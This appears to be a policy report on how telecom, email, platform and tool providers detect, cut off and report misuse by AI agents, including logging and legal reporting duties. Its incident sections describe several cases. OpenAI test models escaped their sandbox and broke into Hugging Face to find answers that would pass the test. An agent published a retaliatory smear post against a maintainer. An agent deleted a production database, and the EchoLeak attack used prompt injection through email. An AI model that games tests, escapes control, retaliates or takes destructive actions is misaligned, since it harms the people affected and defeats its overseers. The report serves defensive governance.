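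| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the number |
| C | It has no relationship with whoever started the call, for example because the call came from abroad |

The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the attestation level to decide whether to block the call or label it suspicious. Even the highest level, A, doesn't show whether a person or an agent is speaking, or whether the message is true.

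### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 20 January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent a script to a New Orleans magician he knew, who used software from the voice company ElevenLabs to record it in President Biden's voice. The recording cost $150. The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) reports that 9,581 calls played it to potential voters the next evening, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary. The message told them to "save" their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in the general election.

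Kramer also chose the number that appeared on voters' phones. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden, according to Fortune (2024). Confused voters began calling her.

Kramer had hired a firm called Voice Broadcasting, which placed the calls using equipment that belonged to a related company, Life Corporation. Life passed many of the calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom, which put them on the phone network. Lingo signed 3,978 calls at level A without checking whether Kramer could use Sullivan's number. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo relied instead on Life's written assurance that it would identify its own customers and verify their numbers, on Lingo's earlier checks on Life, and on Life's 16-year record as a customer.

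The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. It proposed a separate $2 million penalty for Lingo's false signatures and settled for $1 million, or about $250 a call. Neither case relied on the TCPA's consent rules (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls*, 2024).

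Lingo told Fortune that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed federal rules and industry standards. But the FCC's case concerned Lingo's own statement that it had verified the number, so the case didn't depend on who produced the message.

Under the settlement, Lingo can give a call level A only if Lingo itself supplied the caller's number. It must collect business records and tax numbers from companies that buy the kind of connection Life used. It can't accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for calls. Before it carries another company's traffic, it must confirm that the company has answered recent requests to trace suspicious calls.

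Kramer has paid much less than the headline figures. A state jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had argued that the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. That November, a federal court ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued with the League of Women Voters. He had never appeared in the case, and the court entered judgment against him on every claim, including one under the TCPA. Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that he refused to pay either the voters or the FCC. Voice Broadcasting and Life settled with the plaintiffs in May 2025, according to League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent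 Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025).

The FCC can't force anyone to pay its fine until the government wins a fresh jury trial. In June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to issue fines without a jury only because of this limit, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains. Lingo, by contrast, accepted its penalty as a debt and waived its right to such a trial. A carrier has good reason to settle, because it can't do business if other carriers refuse its calls. Two weeks after the robocalls, the FCC had told other carriers they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo didn't act within 48 hours.

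An agent could now write the script, generate the voice and order the calls itself, but the carrier would still have to find out whether the caller may use the number. An operator with a million users is in much the same position as Life was, and a carrier that accepts the operator's word for every user would repeat Lingo's mistake.

### What carriers must do now

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out the current duties. A carrier must take effective steps to keep its customers from making illegal calls. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the carriers that hand it traffic aren't using it for large volumes of illegal calls. Each carrier files its plan for doing this in a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database. Carriers may accept calls only from other carriers listed there, so removal from the register cuts a carrier off from the network.

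The FCC used this power on 13 November 2026, when it blocked eight carriers that had ignored requests to trace suspicious calls. Carriers must answer these requests within 24 hours. Other carriers had two days to stop accepting the blocked carriers' traffic, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Law360's *FCC Boots Call Provider From US Networks Over Robocalls* describes a similar order against a Denver company whose plans to stop illegal robocalls never satisfied the agency.

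| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Consent for calls with AI voices | In force |
| General duties to know customers and upstream carriers | In force |
| A name, address and government ID number from every new or renewing customer, and more from those who call in bulk | Under consultation since April 2026 |
| Penalties for each illegal call when a carrier fails to know its customer | Proposed in April 2026 |
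| Detailed checks on upstream carriers, and stricter standards for levels A, B and C | Proposed in May 2026 |
| New certifications for internet phone companies that want direct access to US numbers | Adopted in November 2026 |

The May proposal would also extend the duty on upstream carriers, which now covers large volumes of illegal traffic, to all illegal calls, according to the National Law Review. The November rules are partly meant to counter espionage. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers.

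Per-call penalties would matter most to carriers that serve agents. If a carrier admitted one careless operator without proper checks and that operator's agent made 10,000 illegal calls, the carrier could face 10,000 penalties.

### Registering business texts

The TCPA's rules on automatic dialling do less to limit texts. In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), the Supreme Court restricted those rules to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence, which an agent working through a customer list doesn't do. Marketing texts to people on the national do-not-call list may still be illegal, though courts disagree about whether a text counts as a call under the do-not-call rules.

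The mobile networks' own rules matter more in practice. A US business that sends texts by software from an ordinary ten-digit number must first register itself and its "campaign", usually through its messaging provider. It supplies its tax number, the purpose of the texts, sample messages and an explanation of how recipients agreed to get them. The networks block unregistered texts and limit the volume of registered ones. T-Mobile's daily limits have ranged from 2,000 messages for the least trusted businesses to 200,000 for the most trusted.

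A business has to know roughly what it will send when it registers a campaign. If a dentist registers appointment reminders and the agent starts offering discounts on tooth whitening, the texts no longer match the campaign, and the network may suspend it. The messaging provider can prevent this by giving the agent fixed templates and letting it fill in only the name and time.

A personal agent that texts from its user's own phone doesn't go through registration at all, because the network sees an ordinary customer.

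### Limits on bulk email

US law places few duties on companies that merely carry email. The CAN-SPAM Act requires senders of commercial email to identify themselves honestly and let recipients opt out, but it exempts the "routine conveyance" of someone else's message. So an email service would not normally face a penalty like Lingo's.

The large mailbox providers fill much of the gap. Since February 2024, Google has applied stricter rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must prove that their mail comes from the domain it names and let recipients unsubscribe from marketing with one click. They must also keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages delivered to inboxes, and preferably below 0.1%. Yahoo has similar rules, and in May 2025 Microsoft began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail.

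If all 5,000 messages reach inboxes, 15 complaints are a rate of 0.3% and five are 0.1%. Suppose an operator sends those messages from one domain for 100 customers, with 50 messages each. If one customer's agent draws complaints from 15 of its 50 recipients, the whole domain reaches the 0.3% limit, and Gmail may start sending the other 99 customers' mail to spam folders. The operator's email service should therefore give each customer a separate sending domain and stop the offending agent before complaints accumulate.

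A complaint limit lets recipients decide what is unwanted, so the provider doesn't have to judge the message. But it works only after people have received the mail, and an organised group can misuse the limit by reporting a sender it dislikes.

Agents can also send a lot of mail without any one account becoming a bulk sender. Google limits an ordinary Gmail account to about 500 messages a day. An attacker who hijacked the agents of 1,000 users could send about 500,000 messages a day within that limit. To detect this, Google would have to notice that many accounts had changed their behaviour at once.

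### Automated accounts on social platforms

Most large platforms allow some automation and use their terms to control it. GitHub permits an automated account if a person sets it up, accepts the terms for it and takes responsibility for what it does. X requires approval for AI bots that reply to people automatically. In February 2026, it stopped most software from replying through its standard interface unless the other person had mentioned or quoted the replying account. This restriction prevents a lot of unwanted contact without anyone having to judge what a reply says.

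US law puts little pressure on platforms to go further. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects them from liability for what others post. California prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote, but the law applies to whoever uses the bot and expressly exempts the platform.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the content and doesn't act quickly. It must let people report illegal posts and give users reasons when it removes their posts. All but the smallest platforms must also warn, and then suspend, accounts that frequently post clearly illegal content. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce wider risks, including those from automated or fake use of the service,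 and can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't ban automated accounts or require platforms to monitor everything. Companies that only transmit messages have broader protection and fewer duties.

### What agents have sent so far

In early 2026, Bloomberg reported that the assistant OpenClaw had sent more than 500 messages to the software engineer Chris Boyd and his wife, and had messaged other contacts, after Boyd gave it access to iMessage. A cap of 20 messages an hour would have made this a minor nuisance.

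On Christmas Day 2025, an agent in AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by emailing him to thank him for his work. Agents in the same experiment had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists. Most contained errors or inventions, though many went to addresses the agents had made up. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. An instruction like this is weaker than a limit built into the mail service, and the agents had sent far too few emails to trigger Google's rules for bulk senders.

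One post can do more harm than hundreds of emails. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human to make the contribution. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology, and its operator eventually came forward anonymously. GitHub's terms made a person responsible for the account, but they didn't help Shambaugh identify that person.

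Reddit dealt with a more deliberate case in 2025. Researchers at the University of Zurich had tested how persuasive AI-written comments were by posting more than 1,700 of them in a debating forum, some under invented identities such as a survivor of sexual assault. The researchers said they had checked the comments before posting, so the software had less freedom than most agents. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Its chief executive then announced that the company would use outside services to verify that users were human.

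In April 2025, the security company SentinelOne described AkiraBot, a commercial spammer's tool that used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each target. It got spam onto at least 80,000 websites, mostly through contact forms and chat boxes. OpenAI disabled the API key the tool used. Filters that look for repeated text do little against such a tool, but limits on how much one sender can submit still work.

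### Objections to screening content and senders

A provider that screens messages by content has to read people's private messages or have software read them, which it can't do if the service encrypts them end to end. Filters also make mistakes, which can look politically motivated. The Republican National Committee sued Google for sending its fundraising emails to spam folders. A court dismissed the case, but many of the party's supporters still suspect bias.

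In the US, laws about content are also harder to defend in court. In Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exemption that allowed robocalls to collect government debts, because it favoured some messages over others, but the Court left the general ban on robocalls in place. In 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive AI content about elections, one on free-speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with Section 230. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so a messaging service can choose to screen content. But if a few services carry most messages, their screening mistakes can silence people almost as effectively as a law.

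Identity checks don't require anyone to read messages, but they can deter whistleblowers and other anonymous speakers. The Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995). In its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the FCC asks how to reduce the privacy risks of its proposed checks and whether stricter checks should apply only to high-volume callers.

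That would be a sensible compromise for agents too. A messaging service could let anyone's agent write to, say, 50 people a day without extra checks, and require a verified identity for more. Most spammers need to message thousands of strangers a day, but few whistleblowers do.

Limits on volume raise the fewest objections, because they apply equally to every opinion and the provider only has to count messages. They can still hurt a union organising a strike or a charity responding to a flood, so such groups need a quick way to get a higher limit. Volume limits also don't stop a single vicious post like the one about Shambaugh. The platform needs a complaints process to deal with such posts, and a way to reach the person responsible for the agent. It then has to judge content, but only in posts that someone has complained about.

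## Detecting misuse, cutting off access and reporting incidents

A tool provider can usually tell from its own records what an agent did, but it often needs the operator's records to find out why. If something goes wrong, the provider has to cut off the right agent, undo what it can and work out which laws require a report. Most of those laws cover accidents as well as attacks, so they can require a report even when the agent caused the harm with a valid token.

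### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring software found the break-in by connecting several warning signs. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, and it used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days.

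But the log didn't show who was responsible. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model the intruder had used. OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape in their own systems only the following weekend, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

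Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Other providers should have such a model ready before they need it.

### What to log

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find few documented systems that reliably achieve all three. A useful log entry for the payment to the plumber's supposed new account might look like this:

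| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and call number | 3 December, 14:02:11, call 90417 |
| User | Customer 5512 |
| Operator | The company that runs the assistant, confirmed by its signature |
| Agent | Instance 88 |
| Token | Number 301, which permits payments of up to £2,000 |
| Action | Pay £1,800 to a new payee, account ending 4471 |
| Decision | Allowed under version 12 of the payment rules |
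| Approval | The customer confirmed the payee and amount in the provider's app at 14:01:50 |
| Result | Paid at 14:02:13 |

The log should contain the token's number but not the token itself, so that people who read the log can't use the token. It should also include calls that the provider refused or left pending. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), a log of prompts and tool names can fail as evidence if it omits approvals or the caller's identity. The same paper found that checking a call before it runs takes less than ten milliseconds and also produces a log entry, so speed is not a good reason to go without a log.

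An intruder may try to hide the evidence. The thief who used Drift's tokens deleted the export jobs, but Larsen and colleagues found that the deletion hadn't affected the logs. A provider should keep its logs where no agent's token can change them.

The provider can also chain log entries together by putting a hash of each entry into the next one. If somebody changes £1,800 to £180 in entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the provider should regularly send the latest one to another company. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends this outside checkpoint. It also recommends checking the log for missing entries against a record that the agent doesn't write, because a chain can't reveal a payment that nobody logged. If the provider's accounts show 1,204 payments by agents today and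 the log shows 1,203, the log is missing one.

### Working out who was at fault

Suppose the customer disputes the £1,800 payment. If the token had permitted only £500, the log would show that the provider accepted a call it should have refused. If the entry is as shown above, the customer approved this exact payment, although the doctored invoice may have deceived them as well as the agent.

The log is less useful if the approval came through the operator, because it then proves only that the operator told the provider the customer had agreed. If the operator has no record of the customer's agreement, the operator is probably at fault.

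If the payment was within the token's limits and needed no approval, the log shows that the provider followed its own rules, though the rules may have been too lax. The log can't show why the agent requested £1,800. To find that out, an investigator needs the customer's request, the invoice text and the model's output, all of which the operator holds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends that developers log the plans an agent rejected and how the material it read influenced its decisions.

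Without such records, it can be impossible to tell why an agent failed. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) examined EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. From public information, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures may need different fixes.

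The provider has evidence that the operator lacks, such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after the agent's visit. The user may be the only one who knows which accounts they connected. A provider's contract should therefore require the operator to preserve its records as soon as either company reports a problem.

### Who may read the log, and for how long

A log that can settle disputes also reveals whom a customer pays and which clinics they visit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving each type of reader a different view. Users would see the important steps, and auditors would also see the token's scope and the version of the rules. An outsider affected by an action would see only that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and how to seek a remedy. The real plumber could then find out what happened to the missing payment without seeing the customer's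 other bills.

A records company can log that an agent read Ana's allergy list without copying the list into the log. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, since a visit to a particular clinic can reveal an illness by itself. Logging each action is justified for payments and changes to medical records despite that risk, but it is much harder to justify for an agent that looks up train times, where daily totals would probably be enough.

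If a company deletes its records too soon, nobody can investigate. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. The median incident in Manifold's public record took 70 days to come to light, so a 30-day limit would have erased the operator's evidence in at least half the cases. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for agents that handle money or use people's accounts. A provider could keep full details for six months, then delete the contents of each call but keep a basic record of it until the deadline for legal claims has passed.

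### Signs of misuse

A provider can often notice when an agent's calls no longer match its job. In the Drift theft, for example, unfamiliar software began using a sales chatbot's tokens to export records. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) explains that traditional monitoring missed this because the activity came from an integration that customers had already approved. Providers should therefore compare approved agents with their own past behaviour, as well as watching for unknown ones.

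Other signs include payments just below a limit, reuse of an old refresh token, and many customers' agents paying the same new account. A long run of refused calls may mean an agent is testing what its token permits. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed.

A provider is unlikely to detect a hijacking that looks like ordinary work, such as a single payment of a normal size to a plausible payee. It also can't see what the agent does through other companies' services. If the agent is new, the provider has no history to compare its activity with.

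### Cutting off an agent

1. The provider refuses all new calls from the agent, even those with tokens that haven't expired.
2. It revokes the agent's refresh token and access tokens.
3. It ends any website sessions the agent has open, and looks for access the agent has created for itself or others, such as new keys, email forwarding rules and scheduled payments.
4. It holds the agent's queued actions and deals with any that are half done.
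5. It tells the user and the operator through a channel the agent can't read, and asks the operator to preserve its records.

Revoking a token doesn't always stop it at once, though some providers assume it does. OAuth's revocation standard recommends, but doesn't require, that cancelling a refresh token also cancel the access tokens issued from it. If the provider's servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, an hour-long token may keep working for up to an hour after it is revoked. A hijacked agent that sends $500 every three minutes could take another $10,000 in that time. With five-minute tokens, it could make at most two more payments. A shared list of revoked tokens prevents this if every server checks it, and the provider can remove each token from the list once it expires.

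When cutting off an agent partway through an action, the provider should finish, stop or reverse the action, whichever is safest. A bank should complete or reverse a transfer rather than leave money debited from one account but not credited to the other. A mail service that has sent 3,000 of 10,000 suspicious messages should stop there. At a pumping station, staff may need to bring the equipment to a safe state before they disconnect the agent. The provider should record which steps are complete so that a replacement agent doesn't repeat them.

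The provider also has to decide how many agents to suspend.

| What the provider suspends | When this makes sense | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Only that agent's calls look wrong | One customer |
| One operator | Somebody has stolen the operator's keys, or many of its agents misbehave at once | All the operator's customers |
| All agents | The tool itself has a flaw, or the provider can't tell how far an attack has spread | Everyone who relies on an agent |

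Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August 2025. Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that Salesforce disabled the connection to Drift on 28 August and to every other Salesloft product later that day. It restored the other connections on 7 September, after the security company Mandiant had checked Salesloft's repairs, but kept Drift disconnected. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the systems behind Salesloft's main product, so the ten-day suspension was probably broader than necessary, though Salesforce couldn't have known that on 28 August.

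### Restoring data and money

To restore data, a provider needs a copy from before the agent's first wrong action, which may have happened long before anyone noticed. But restoring the whole copy would erase everyone else's later work. Suppose an agent wrongly altered 200 patient records over three days while staff updated 5,000. The records company should use its log to reverse only the agent's changes, and have a person check any record that staff have edited since. It also has to make sure the old copy doesn't reactivate revoked tokens.

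Eleven days before an agent deleted PocketOS's database, another Railway customer lost a storage volume through the same interface. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent. If Railway had introduced its 48-hour delay after that loss, PocketOS might have been able to undo its deletion immediately.

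For a payment, the sending bank should immediately use the account number in the log to ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the thief has already moved it, the liability rules determine who bears the loss.

### Wrongful cut-offs and appeals

Even a good detector will cut off many agents that are working normally. Suppose a payment service serves a million agents a day and attackers have hijacked 100 of them. Its software catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 0.5% of the others, which is about 5,000 agents. If the service suspends every flagged agent, about 98% of the suspensions will be mistakes. It should respond to weak evidence with a milder step, such as asking the user to confirm the next payment, and suspend agents immediately only when the evidence is strong or the tool is dangerous.

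The law requires some providers to justify cutting off access. Under PSD2, an EU bank can refuse access to a licensed payment initiation provider only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must tell the customer, report the refusal to its regulator, and restore access when the reason no longer applies. The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to accept complaints about a suspension for at least six months afterwards, and they can't use software alone to decide those complaints. Many other providers, especially in the US, owe an operator little more than their contract promises.

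Those providers should offer an appeal anyway. They should tell the user and the operator which calls led to the suspension, unless the details would help an attacker. Somebody who wasn't involved in the decision should review it. A business whose agent pays its staff may need an answer the same day. Meanwhile, the user should still be able to use the service by hand. The person appealing should prove their identity through a channel the agent can't use, or a hijacked agent could appeal its own suspension.

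### Reporting deadlines

The table gives the main deadlines. Its last column applies each law's definitions to an agent with valid credentials, and a regulator might interpret them differently.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does an agent's harmful act with valid credentials count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HIPAA** | Access to or use or disclosure of unsecured patient data that HIPAA doesn't permit, unless compromise is unlikely | Patients within 60 days of discovery; HHS at the same time for 500 or more people, otherwise within 60 days of the end of the year | Yes, if the agent had no permitted reason |
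| **GDPR** | A security breach that destroys, alters or exposes personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The regulator within 72 hours of awareness; the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high | Usually, because accidents count |
| **NIS2** | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | First warning within 24 hours of awareness, details within 72 hours, final report a month after that | Yes, if it is serious enough |
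| **DORA** | A major technology incident at a bank or other financial company | Four hours after the company classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update within 72 hours of the first report; a final report a month after the update | Yes, if it harms the company's systems or data and is serious enough |
| **US banking rule** | Harm to systems or data that materially disrupts a bank, or is likely to | The regulator within 36 hours of the bank's determination | Yes, even without an attacker, but only if it is serious enough |
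| **Grid rules (CIP-008)** | A malicious act or suspicious event that compromises or disrupts certain control systems | One hour after the utility decides it is reportable; certain attempts by the end of the next day | A hijacking does; an innocent error may not |
| **Cyber Resilience Act** | An actively exploited vulnerability, or an incident that severely affects a product's security | First warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability, or a month after the details for an incident | Only if the case involves one of these |

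A single mistaken payment of $4,000 wouldn't normally trigger any of the banking reports. But if an agent deletes a database of customers' personal details, the GDPR can apply even if the company recovers the data, because a temporary loss of access can be a breach.

The provider's customer often has to make the report. A company that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. A supplier to US banks must tell the affected banks as soon as possible about a serious disruption that lasts, or is likely to last, four hours or more. The same incident can require several reports. DORA replaces NIS2's reporting rules for the financial companies it covers, but a bank that leaks customers' data may still have to report under the GDPR. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* warns that a US utility may owe reports to several federal agencies, each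 with its own definition and deadline.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring companies to report only if the risk to people is high. Member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks with the other EU institutions come next, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

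The US law CIRCIA will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending in November. CISA's new voluntary form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, none of which fits well when an agent uses a valid token to delete the wrong data.

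### Proposals for reporting agents' incidents

Laws written specifically for AI mostly make developers responsible for reporting incidents. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the attack was reportable under that Act but that future attacks may not be.

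GovAI wants developers to report near misses, preserve specified data and make their agents easier to identify. It also proposes independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Of these measures, making agents easier to identify would have helped Hugging Face the most. The earlier loss of a volume at Railway is a good reason to learn from smaller failures too.

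*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that independent reporting should also cover agents and open models. It cites a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. The developer of a downloaded model may not know about such an attack, so the companies whose services the attack reached would have to report it.

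Public databases can't yet do this job well because they rely mainly on news reports and voluntary submissions. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes that case as an AI incident. Its AI-generated summary mentions significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. Ezell and colleagues propose that reports name the tool and its version, describe what it let the agent do, and include logs without sensitive details. Investigators could request the full records in serious cases. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), it is still an open question which incidents companies should have to report and how much information they should give at each stage.

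### Warning other providers

A provider that catches a hijacked agent can help other providers that the same agent uses. After the Drift theft, Google published the attacker's network addresses and the names its software had used, so that other companies could search their logs for them. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share such information, and requires them to remove personal details they know are irrelevant to the threat. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that business groups have asked Congress to renew the act for another ten years.

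Providers can share a stolen token's number or an attacker's address with little harm to anyone else, but naming a suspected operator is riskier. One provider's mistake could shut a small company out of every service at once, and a competitor might deliberately make a false accusation. A warning that names an operator should include the evidence and an expiry date, and the operator should be able to see it and have errors corrected. Other providers should treat it as a reason to check their own logs before they suspend anyone.
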